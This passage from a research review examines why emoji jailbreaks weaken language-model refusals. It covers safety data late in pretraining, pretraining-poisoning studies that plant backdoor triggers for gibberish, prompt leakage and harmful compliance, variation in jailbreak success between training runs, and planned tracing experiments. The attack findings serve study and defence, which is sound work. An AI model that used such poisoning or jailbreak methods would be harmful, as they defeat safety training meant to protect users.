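The table compares erosion after ordinary web text and after safety text, in percentage points.

| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (harmful requests only) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The final 500 million tokens thus made a difference that appeared only when training continued after fine-tuning. These results are all for plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. Refusals that survive further training might also be harder to bypass with a clever prompt, but the study didn't test this.

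The safety text contained plenty of harmful material, since it described harmful scenarios and gave unsafe draft answers before criticising or revising them. The discussions of values contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection. This suggests that the models weren't simply copying refusal phrases, and that harmful text can strengthen refusals when criticism accompanies it. If so, the number of harmful pages in a corpus is a poor guide to its effect on safety unless the count separates pages that promote harm from pages that warn against it.

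To test whether timing mattered, the researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. Because both branches saw the same text, the difference must come from the order or from chance.

This order control avoids mixing the timing of data with its amount, a problem in some other studies of timing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that receive safety-related text from the start of pretraining with models that receive it only after 20% or more of their pretraining tokens. The models that start earlier also see more safety text in total.

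Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they replaced preference tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the refusal rate fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, although both learned the task equally well. In Pythia, a second family of models, it fell 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The Pythia branches started with different refusal rates, so this comparison is less well controlled.

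The three repetitions behind the main figures varied only the later training. All the branches came from one pretraining run, which removes one source of chance differences but leaves open whether the results would hold for another run. The Pythia result makes this less worrying.

The protection was smaller in models that had already had much more pretraining. With the same 500 million tokens, the difference in erosion was 9.1 points for a model that had processed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion, and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 9.1 figure differs slightly from the gap in the table because it includes some test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The 3.0 figure is uncertain because it varied by more than 3 points between repetitions.

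The end of pretraining may still matter for large models. At 4 trillion tokens, the final 500 million were only about 0.01% of the total, compared with 1% in the main experiment. When the researchers shrank the window to 0.01% for the less trained model, the effect nearly vanished there too, so the relative amount seems to matter. Olmo 3's midtraining stage was about 1.7% of the size of its main pretraining stage, so a developer could plausibly change a large enough share of the data to have an effect. Nobody has tested whether the effect would return at that scale.

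The branch trained with the safety text also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. When a classifier was used to measure harmful content in the answers, not just refusals, there was at most a weak difference between the two branches. So the safety text preserved the model's tendency to refuse without clearly reducing harmful content in its answers.

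### Planting a behaviour on purpose

Planting an association in the training data, known as poisoning, is the most direct way to test whether text can attach a behaviour to a symbol. Researchers usually study poisoning as an attack, since anyone can publish text that may end up in a corpus, but it is also a useful experiment for explaining jailbreaks. If thousands of examples in which a phrase precedes a harmful answer can't turn that phrase into a jailbreak, incidental spam around an emoji seems even less likely to do so.

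Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.1% of the data with poisoned documents, written as conversations between a user and an assistant. They planted one of four behaviours in each model:

- writing gibberish after a trigger phrase
- repeating the earlier part of the prompt after a trigger phrase, which could expose private instructions
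- complying with harmful requests after a trigger phrase
- favouring a certain product or false claim, with no trigger

Three of the four behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning for helpfulness and safety. Given the trigger for gibberish, some models produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers, but they wrote normally without the trigger. This behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

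When the planted jailbreak trigger followed a harmful request, poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had failed to learn the behaviour even before safety training, so safety training does not explain the result. The trigger did change the models' output, but often into repetitive nonsense instead of a coherent harmful answer.

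Models can easily learn to produce gibberish because any gibberish will do, but a harmful answer has to fit the request, so the model must already be able to hold a conversation. These models received only about 5% as much pretraining as the full OLMo models. A more capable model might learn the same association easily.

This limits what we can infer about emojis from the failure. The poisoned text amounted to about 100 million tokens and consistently linked one phrase to harmful compliance, which is a much clearer pattern than an emoji in a Viagra advert. Its failure to produce a jailbreak is some evidence against the contamination hypothesis. But the models may have been too weak to show the effect, and those that Cui and colleagues jailbroke with emojis were much more capable.

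In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and again used a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

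The number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the corpus. This supports the earlier point that an emoji could be rare in a corpus and still acquire a firm association. But the poisoned documents all reinforced the same association, while an emoji appears in jokes, recipes and birthday wishes as well as scams. A few hundred consistent examples may influence a model more than many thousands of mixed ones.

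Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish trigger survives safety training. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The behaviour slowly weakened as they continued pretraining the model on clean text.

The same researchers succeeded in planting a jailbreak only in post-training. They fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, on a mixture of harmless examples, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and mostly refused them otherwise. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A phrase can therefore act as a jailbreak if a capable model learns to associate it with compliance, which suggests that the attempt to plant one in pretraining failed because the models were weak.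 It is unclear whether an association learned in pretraining would survive later safety training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that post-training can bring out a planted behaviour as well as suppress it. Researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models that were then trained to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The finished models, which had 1.7 or 4 billion weights, produced a planted output when they encountered the trigger, but did so at most 0.06% of the time without it. The behaviour emerged during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned the format for issuing commands. Preference tuning hardly changed it, and reinforcement learning sometimes reduced it slightly.

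Poisoned documents that stated the association also worked much better than documents that demonstrated it. If the same holds for natural text, an emoji's effect might depend less on how often it appears in scams than on whether pages explain what it means to scammers. But the planted output was a fixed response, which is closer to gibberish than to a suitable answer to a harmful request.

All these experiments put the text into the training data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a different case in which someone had planted jailbreak text online and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max apparently retrieved it through a search tool instead of learning it in training.

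## Pretraining again on the same data

A jailbreak can work on one model and fail on another even if both have the same data, design and safety training, because chance affects every pretraining run. Measuring this effect requires pretraining on the same data more than once. *PolyPythias* (2025) did this ten times at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling stayed largely stable from run to run, but none of those models had learned to refuse. Chang and colleagues appear to be the first to repeat pretraining runs and compare how the resulting models respond to jailbreaks.

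### 150 models from 25 data recipes

They started with DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. It covers 25 data recipes from five families of mostly web text, including C4 and FineWeb. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training text. All the models have the same architecture, a transformer similar to Llama.

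Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 pretrained models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the resulting 150 models, or about 9.6 million answers in all. A collection called WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 of the prompts. The other 1,212, from HarmBench, combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, which are reusable wrappers such as a role-play scenario.

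The researchers compared models by correlating their vulnerability profiles. With only 20 answers per prompt, each rate is a rough estimate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The following formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation a profile would have with a second profile built from 20 new answers by the same model. The researchers estimated it by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones. For a typical pair of runs on the same data, the measured correlation was 0.771 and both reliabilities were about 0.95. Dividing 0.771 by 0.95 gives about 0.81.

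### Which jailbreaks work on a model

The table shows the average corrected correlation for three kinds of pair. For the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, the last column shows the percentage that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Also reliable on the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 |
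| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run, so they weren't looking for this result.

Complete reversals are rare, however. For two runs on the same data, only about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison got past one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. A new run usually changes how often a jailbreak works, but seldom stops it from working.

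The correlations are all fairly high partly because some templates are strong, and some requests are easy to refuse, regardless of the model. For the HarmBench prompts, the researchers estimated these general effects and subtracted them to isolate how well a particular template works with a particular request. The correlation for this remainder was 0.946 within a run, but 0.421 between runs on the same data and 0.365 between recipes. So the same templates tend to be strong across runs, but the requests each one works on vary much more.

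The strongest template can also differ between pretraining runs on the same data. The same one of the 91 templates was strongest on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training order. Each template's success rate comes from just 5 to 24 prompts, so many of the leads were small. But even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points, their ranking reversed in another run about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% when only the post-training order changed.

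The automated judge misses many refusals, which could distort these comparisons. Copies of one run give nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 (uncertainty range 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels. The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than in the main figures.

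### How often a model breaks

The data recipe matters more for a model's average non-refusal rate. It accounts for 49% of the variance between models (12% to 70%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% for the post-training order (11% to 37%).

This doesn't contradict the result on individual prompts, because a correlation doesn't depend on average failure rates. If model A fails to refuse four prompts 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and model B fails 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, their rates correlate perfectly even though B fails more often. So the data recipe could raise or lower all the rates together, while the pretraining run changes which prompts the model fails on most often.

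Assuming the influences add up, the correlations also give a rough breakdown of the profiles. Models with different recipes have 0.779 in common, sharing a recipe adds 0.032, and sharing a run adds 0.173. The remaining 0.016 comes from the post-training order. The table compares this breakdown with the one for average rates, in percent.

| Source | Variation between prompts | Variation between models' averages |
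|---|---|---|
| Common to all the models | 78 | none |
| Data recipe | 3 | 49 |
| Pretraining run | 17 | 32 |
| Post-training order | 2 | 19 |

After a correction for the judge's errors, the averages range from 21% to 36% across the 150 models, so the recipe explains about half of a fairly small spread. With another judge model, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's was 49%. The finding about individual prompts held with both judges.

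A comparison of corpora can easily be wrong by chance. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order to their six-model averages 23% of the time.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining run twice with its original seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. If these determined which jailbreaks work, the three runs should have had nearly the same profile. Their average correlation was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for copies of one run.

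The runs diverged because graphics processors don't always do calculations in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short test with three runs from one seed, the weights differed by a few parts per million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

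The team also trained two models that each combined the starting weights of one run with the text order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the text order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. These tests used a single recipe and few runs, so they could have missed a small effect. But they suggest that the profile is specific to each run, and that a developer can't reproduce it just by reusing the seed.

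### What differs inside the models

Each pretraining run seems to develop a similar refusal mechanism but represent it differently. Chang and colleagues found the refusal direction in 12 models from three runs on the same data. The directions were nearly identical within a run (average cosine similarity 0.947) but almost at right angles between runs (−0.021). Removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect.

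The researchers then rotated one model's activations to line up with another's, as Bosco and Srinivasan did for different architectures. After the rotation, removing the other run's direction was on average 90% as effective at reducing refusals of plain harmful requests as removing the model's own direction.

A further experiment tested whether this mechanism explains why different prompts work on different runs. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers adjusted the strength of one model's refusal signal to match its relative strength in a model from another run. They measured the effect as

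share of gap closed = (new correlation − old correlation) / (correlation within a run − old correlation)

In the first three pairs, the correlation between the two models rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Across 12 pairs, the edit closed 49% of the gap on average. When the researchers assigned the signal strengths to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike, so the edit depends on matching each signal strength to its prompt.

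About half of the difference between runs therefore seems to come from how strongly each prompt activates the refusal signal. The cause of the other half is unknown, and the experiment covers only one data recipe.

### Different safety data

The finding that the run matters more than the data recipe holds only when the safety training stays fixed. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of three pretrained models using different public safety examples, but the same number of examples and of refusals of harmful requests. The runs still differed by about as much as before. But when two models came from the same pretraining run, one with the old safety data and one with the new, their profiles had a correlation of only 0.558, so changing the safety data altered the profile more than changing the run did.

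Nearly all of this shift came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390. Only the old safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak. On the HarmBench templates, the correlation was 0.821, higher than the 0.773 between different runs with the same safety data. Safety training therefore seems to matter most for jailbreaks that resemble its examples, while the pretraining run matters more for the rest.

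This supports the idea that coverage matters, but more coverage didn't mean more refusals. The researchers expected the models to become more vulnerable without the WildJailbreak examples, yet the average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%. The new data also differed in other ways, such as containing no refusals of harmless requests.

### Chance at other stages of training

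Other research suggests that pretraining leaves hidden differences that later training reveals. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. The models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but when the researchers fine-tuned them all on the same task, accuracy on cases outside the range of the training examples varied from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually affected accuracy much less. The task was unrelated to safety, but Lu and colleagues found a similar hidden difference in refusals after changing the last stretch of pretraining text.

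*Helping or Herding?* (2023) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. A chatbot's safety training may therefore depend partly on chance in the reward model's pretraining.

Fine-tuning also adds some randomness. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. According to Chang and colleagues, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for about a quarter of prompts, random sampling changed whether a model refused.

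Computer-optimized jailbreaks may be more sensitive to small changes in training than those written by people. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images optimized to make a model comply. One image made its target model give harmful answers about 87.5% of the time. On three models with the same starting weights and overlapping training data, it raised the rate from about 15% to only 40% to 60%. Another image, optimized against a model early in its training, stopped working on later versions of the same model.

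*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers the explanation that the component converting image features into a form the language model can use works differently in each model. When the researchers optimized a jailbreak on the converted features instead of the image, it did transfer. The refusal directions similarly worked in another run only after a rotation. A written prompt doesn't depend on a particular model's internal coordinates in this way, which may be why most of the jailbreaks Chang and colleagues tested worked to some extent on every run.

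### Neither the data nor the design

A jailbreak found on one model may work partly because of chance in that model's pretraining. If so, the training data and architecture would not explain that part of its success, because a model pretrained again with the same data and architecture might be less vulnerable to it.

This affects the evidence for both explanations. In Cui and colleagues' study, emojis had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of that gap could be due to chance. But chance probably doesn't explain why emojis worked on all seven models.

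Comparisons of architectures have the same problem, since they usually include only one pretraining run of each model. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, the gap of about 7 points between Llama and Zamba2 could easily be due to chance variation between pretraining runs, but the gap of 73 points between Llama and Falcon-Mamba is probably too large for that.

Training data could still be the explanation, even though the data recipe has a small effect. The recipes differ in filtering and mixing, but nearly all of them consist mainly of ordinary web pages. If emojis appear beside scams all over the web, models trained on any of these recipes could learn the same association. Its effect would then be part of the 78% that all the models share, not the 3% that depends on the recipe.

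One unusual recipe, which keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rates as most educational, suggests that bigger changes to the data could matter more. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with those from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own runs, so the recipe made nearly as much difference as the run. They also had the highest average non-refusal rate, about 35% after correction, though the margin of error overlaps with those of other recipes. As in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, stricter filtering didn't make the models safer.

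All the models had the same architecture, which could also account for much of the 78%. They shared a tokenizer and most of their post-training too, and the study can't separate these influences from the effect of similar web text.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to leading chatbots, which are much larger and have far more training. Runs on the same data differed at all three sizes Chang and colleagues tested, from 150 million to 1 billion weights. They had predicted the differences would shrink steadily as models grew, but the gap between copies of one run and separate runs was 0.204 at the smallest size, 0.211 at the middle size and 0.171 at the largest. This pattern is too irregular to project to a model hundreds of times bigger.

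## Evidence that would separate the explanations

To find out why emojis weaken refusals, researchers have to change one suspected cause and hold the others constant. They can't do this by comparing released chatbots, which differ in data, design and safety training at once.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) made such a comparison in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, to 82 models from 24 providers and mapped the models so that those with similar answers were close together. A new model's neighbours on the map, combined with its own answers to 50 prompts, were enough to tell fairly reliably whether it was among the most easily jailbroken quarter. Harmless prompts worked about as well for drawing the map as a typical category of harmful ones.

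Knowing which models are alike helps researchers decide which to test first, but it doesn't identify causes. Two models may be alike because they share web text, a network design or safety examples. Testing more models won't separate these causes if developers change all of them together. Any of the explanations could therefore account for the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B in the emoji study.

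### Rival predictions

Each account predicts something different about what happens when researchers change the emojis or the training.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Success rises, emoji by emoji, with the share of toxic contexts, and falls when researchers clean those contexts | Cleaned emojis work as well as before |
| Fragmentation | An emoji with its own token is a weaker jailbreak, even if its contexts stay the same | Whole and fragmented emojis work equally well |
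| Coverage gap | Safety examples with emojis are enough to restore refusals, and invented symbols from neutral text work as well as real emojis | Invented symbols fail, although the model understands them |
| Architecture | Emojis help more on one design than on another that learned from identical tokens | Equally capable designs show the same rise |
| Run-to-run chance | The most effective emojis change when the same pretraining starts again | The same emojis come out on top in every run |

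More than one prediction could come true. Emojis might work partly because of their contexts and partly because they reach the network in pieces.

A correlation between toxic contexts and success would only weakly support contamination, since an emoji's meaning could cause both the toxic contexts and the success. Cleaning the contexts is a much better test, though it could have the opposite effect to the one in the table. If toxic associations make a model more likely to refuse, as harmful words seem to, cleaning an emoji's contexts would make it a better jailbreak.

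### Cleaning half the emojis

Researchers could test contamination within a single corpus:

1. Choose several hundred emojis that are common in the corpus, and pair up those with similar meanings, frequencies and shares of toxic contexts.
2. Toss a coin to decide which emoji in each pair to clean.
3. Wherever a chosen emoji appears in a toxic document, replace it with a word. Then add the emoji to an equal number of harmless documents.
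4. Pretrain a model on the result, give it ordinary safety training, and test each emoji in harmful requests that contain no other emoji.

The third step leaves the toxic documents in the corpus, so the model can still learn about fraud or hacking from them. It also keeps each emoji's frequency the same and changes only the text around each emoji.

For each emoji, the researchers would measure how far it raises the attack success rate compared with the same sentence without it. Then

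effect of cleaning = average rise for untouched emojis − average rise for cleaned emojis

If untouched emojis raised the rate by 20 points and cleaned ones by 12, toxic contexts would account for 8 of the 20 points.

Comparing the two halves within one model controls for the network, tokenizer, safety training and pretraining run, because both halves share them. Anything that makes one run more vulnerable overall affects both halves, so it largely cancels out. The remaining variation is between emojis. If the rise has a standard deviation of 15 points across emojis, and each half contains 200 emojis, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/200), or 1.5 points, so one model could be enough to reliably detect an effect of about 4 points. A second run should swap the halves, so that every emoji is tested both ways, and a few more runs would show whether the effect recurs.

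Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) set a good precedent for running many small experiments inside one corpus. In *Train Once, Answer All*, they fitted ten into a single pretraining run, with models of up to 2.7 billion weights and 210 billion tokens of text. The experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens in total and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, including two of the planted behaviours from the poisoning work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. In a separate test, they continued the pretraining of existing models and found negligible interference between the experiments.

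Emojis are less independent of one another than those ten experiments were. Most emoji encodings begin with the same two bytes, which Llama 3's tokenizer turns into a single token. Anything the model learns about that token from an untouched emoji also applies to a cleaned one. This would make the two halves look more alike and hide some of the contamination effect. Researchers could check this by comparing models trained on a fully cleaned corpus with models trained on the original. That comparison avoids the leakage but includes chance differences between training runs.

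Cleaning might also make an emoji harder for the model to understand, so the researchers would need to repeat Cui and colleagues' recognition test. If recognition fell along with jailbreak success, the model might no longer understand the request.

### Symbols with no past

Safety examples with emojis are a poor way to separate coverage from contamination, because they could also override a habit learned from scam text. Further training on harmless tasks tends to weaken refusals, so researchers could use it after the safety training to look for such a habit. If the safety examples had only suppressed the habit, refusals should weaken faster for untouched emojis than for cleaned ones. If the examples had supplied missing coverage, there is no obvious reason for the two halves to differ.

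Invented symbols offer a more direct test. Researchers could insert characters that nobody uses into harmless training text, so that the model learns that one means money and another means a key. If these symbols get past refusals as well as real emojis do, then a symbol doesn't need a history of toxic use to work in a jailbreak.

For a fair comparison, the model has to understand the invented symbols about as well as the real emojis. A method developed by Bordt and Pawelczyk could help. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured how well the model knew a set of invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the remaining text. The final measure of knowledge was 0.05, short of the 0.08 target, and the model answered 25% of the relevant questions correctly. Still, adjusting the number of examples during training is probably better than guessing in advance how many a symbol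 needs.

If the model understood the symbols but refused the requests, that would count against the coverage account, because something about the past use of real emojis would have to matter, though that use need not have been toxic. To test this, researchers could put one set of symbols only in descriptions of games and another only in scams, each as often as the neutral set. If the model complied more often with requests written in the game symbols than with those written in the scam symbols, that would count against contamination.

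### Whole emojis and different networks

The fragmentation test can use the same models. Researchers would add whole tokens for half the emojis to a single tokenizer, choosing them at random and independently of which emojis are cleaned. Each model then contains four groups of emojis: cleaned and whole, cleaned and in pieces, untouched and whole, and untouched and in pieces. All the emojis have to be common enough for the model to learn the new tokens properly, because under-trained tokens could themselves weaken refusals.

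This changes less than swapping one existing tokenizer for another would. The tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, for example, differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and several other ways, so a difference in results between two of them can't be attributed to any one of these.

Their results show that a small choice in tokenizer design can matter a lot. When they wrote questions in decorative Unicode letters, accuracy fell by an average of 53% relative to plain text. It fell by only 11% with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. Most of the weaknesses were similar in models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. That is some reason to think small models are adequate for the tokenizer test, although the questions were multiple-choice and the models had not learned to refuse.

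A nearly matched pair of models already exists for testing the architectural explanation. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of Olmo 3 7B that replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. They kept the pretraining close to Olmo 3's and reused much of its post-training, but say they have not considered how the new design affects safety.

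Testing both models with emojis would be easy, but it could reveal only a large difference, because there is one pretraining run of each, the hybrid still has some attention, and its midtraining data was slightly different. Their capabilities differ too. After preference tuning, the hybrid scored about 4 points higher on a knowledge test and 10 to 13 points lower on competition mathematics.

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 60 million to 1 billion weights, on identical data, changing only the architecture. At the largest size, a transformer and a model with no attention had almost the same average prediction error on standard tests (0.682 and 0.677 bits per byte). Comparing such a pair after identical safety training would be a much cleaner test of whether attention matters for jailbreaks.

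### Crossing the causes

The experiments so far could miss causes that work only in combination. Toxic contexts might matter only in a transformer, for example, or only when safety training includes no emojis. To find out, researchers have to test the causes in every combination, as in the hypothetical table of two designs and two corpora near the start.

A full version would combine two corpora (original and fully cleaned), two tokenizers (with and without whole emojis) and two designs, giving eight kinds of pretrained model. Each would be safety-trained in two separate versions, one with emojis among the examples and one without, giving 16 kinds of finished model.

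Two pretraining runs of each of the eight kinds make 16 runs in all. Each corpus, tokenizer and design appears in eight of them, so every run contributes to all three comparisons. The safety comparison needs no further pretraining, because both versions start from the same pretrained models.

### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on how much runs vary and on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. With the spread of 3.44 points per model found in the experiments on repeated pretraining, the number of runs for each recipe is

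n = 2 × (2.8 × 3.44 / difference)², rounded up

The 2.8 is the sum of two standard values, 1.96 and 0.84. Using 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 accounts for chance variation in both recipes.

For a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 2 × (9.632 / 5)² = 7.4, so each recipe needs 8 runs. For 2 points, it gives 46.4, so each needs 47. These figures assume the spread is known. Estimating it from the new runs adds about one run per recipe.

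Interactions between causes take more runs to detect. Testing whether cleaning the corpus helps 5 points more with one tokenizer than with the other requires about 15 runs for each of the four combinations, or 60 in all, because the estimate depends on four noisy averages instead of two. Sixteen runs would be enough to detect a moderate effect of the corpus, the tokenizer or the design, but only a fairly large interaction between them.

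Doing this at the scale of a modern small chatbot would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 16 runs would take 240,000 hours, and the 94 runs needed to detect a 2-point difference would take 1.4 million. Models with 1 billion weights need much less computing time, but they may read emojis too poorly for the jailbreak to work, so it makes sense to check this first on an existing model of that size.

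The spread of 3.44 comes from models with 1 billion weights and ordinary jailbreaks, and the spread for emojis could be larger or smaller. A pilot with a few runs would help estimate it. If contamination caused most of the 52 points that emojis added for GPT-4o, even a small experiment would show it. Many runs are needed mainly if the effect is a few points, in which case contamination would explain little of the jailbreak.

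### Searching an open corpus

An easier option is to study a model whose training text is public, such as Olmo. Researchers could count each emoji's toxic contexts in the text Olmo was trained on, instead of relying on 398 entries from C4. They could also sort those contexts into scams, warnings and games, then compare the counts with how well each emoji works in jailbreaks on Olmo.

With the 61 emojis from the original study, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.35 and would probably miss weaker ones. It would need about 85 emojis to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Testing several hundred emojis would take few resources, and finding no correlation among them would be real evidence against contamination.

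*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's full training data, including post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds on average. If the model copied a harmful answer from a web page, the system could find the page.

A match shows where a phrase occurs but doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by a large OLMo 2 model. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably short, which would account for some of this difference. But a model's decision to comply also takes only a few words, and an opening such as "Here is" would match many harmless pages.

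Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after researchers renamed the variables in code snippets, *OLMoTrace* did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, except on very short passages. An answer that paraphrases a web page would cause the same problem.

### Tracing an answer to its causes

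Influence functions aim at the causal question. They estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had been missing from its training, without training the model again. In simplified form,

influence = (gradient of output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of document)

Each gradient describes how small changes to the weights would alter the model's prediction error on either the output or the document. A document gets a high score if learning from it also makes the output more likely. H describes the curvature of the training error around the final weights. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so the methods approximate it, each in a different way.

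For the emoji case, researchers could calculate each document's influence on a compliant opening, subtract its influence on a refusal, and rank the documents by the difference. If the contamination explanation is right, scam pages containing the emoji should rank near the top, though it is unclear how far such a ranking can be trusted.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the methods by pretraining small models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammar rule or fact. They kept the cases that only the full model got right, and checked whether the removed sentences ranked among the ten most influential. For one grammar rule, up to 86% of the top ten were sentences of the removed kind. For another it was at most 30%, and for facts 26% to 35%, depending on the corpus. Many of the others were indirectly relevant, such as sentences that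 mentioned Paris but not France. The methods are therefore better at finding related text than at finding the text that taught the model the rule or fact.

An emoji's associations would be especially hard to trace because they come from so many documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced its success to almost zero.

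Part of the problem is that standard methods give little weight to words the model already predicts well. If the model gives a word probability p, the usual gradient is only (1 − p) times as large as one based on the word's odds, or 1% as large when p = 0.99. Switching to the odds and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. That result comes from fine-tuning on invented facts, and nobody has shown that the method works for refusals.

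The most relevant failure of tracing methods is that they tend to confuse text that promotes harm with text that rejects it, and a test of contamination has to tell the two apart. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and used tracing methods to find them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called LESS scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.37 when the harmless set included refusals written in a similar style to the unsafe examples. With the same change, the score of WildGuard, a classifier that judges only the text, went from 0.83 to 0.82.

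The choice of method can also affect the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. Researchers should therefore choose their methods before seeing the results, and include a keyword search for comparison. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, a keyword search found one grammar rule perfectly, beating every influence method.

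Tracing is probably most useful for choosing which documents to remove in a retraining experiment. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for grammar, and removing the most influential sentences hurt the model more than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. An equivalent experiment for emojis would remove the top-ranked documents from one copy of the corpus and random documents containing the same emojis from another, then pretrain a model on each.
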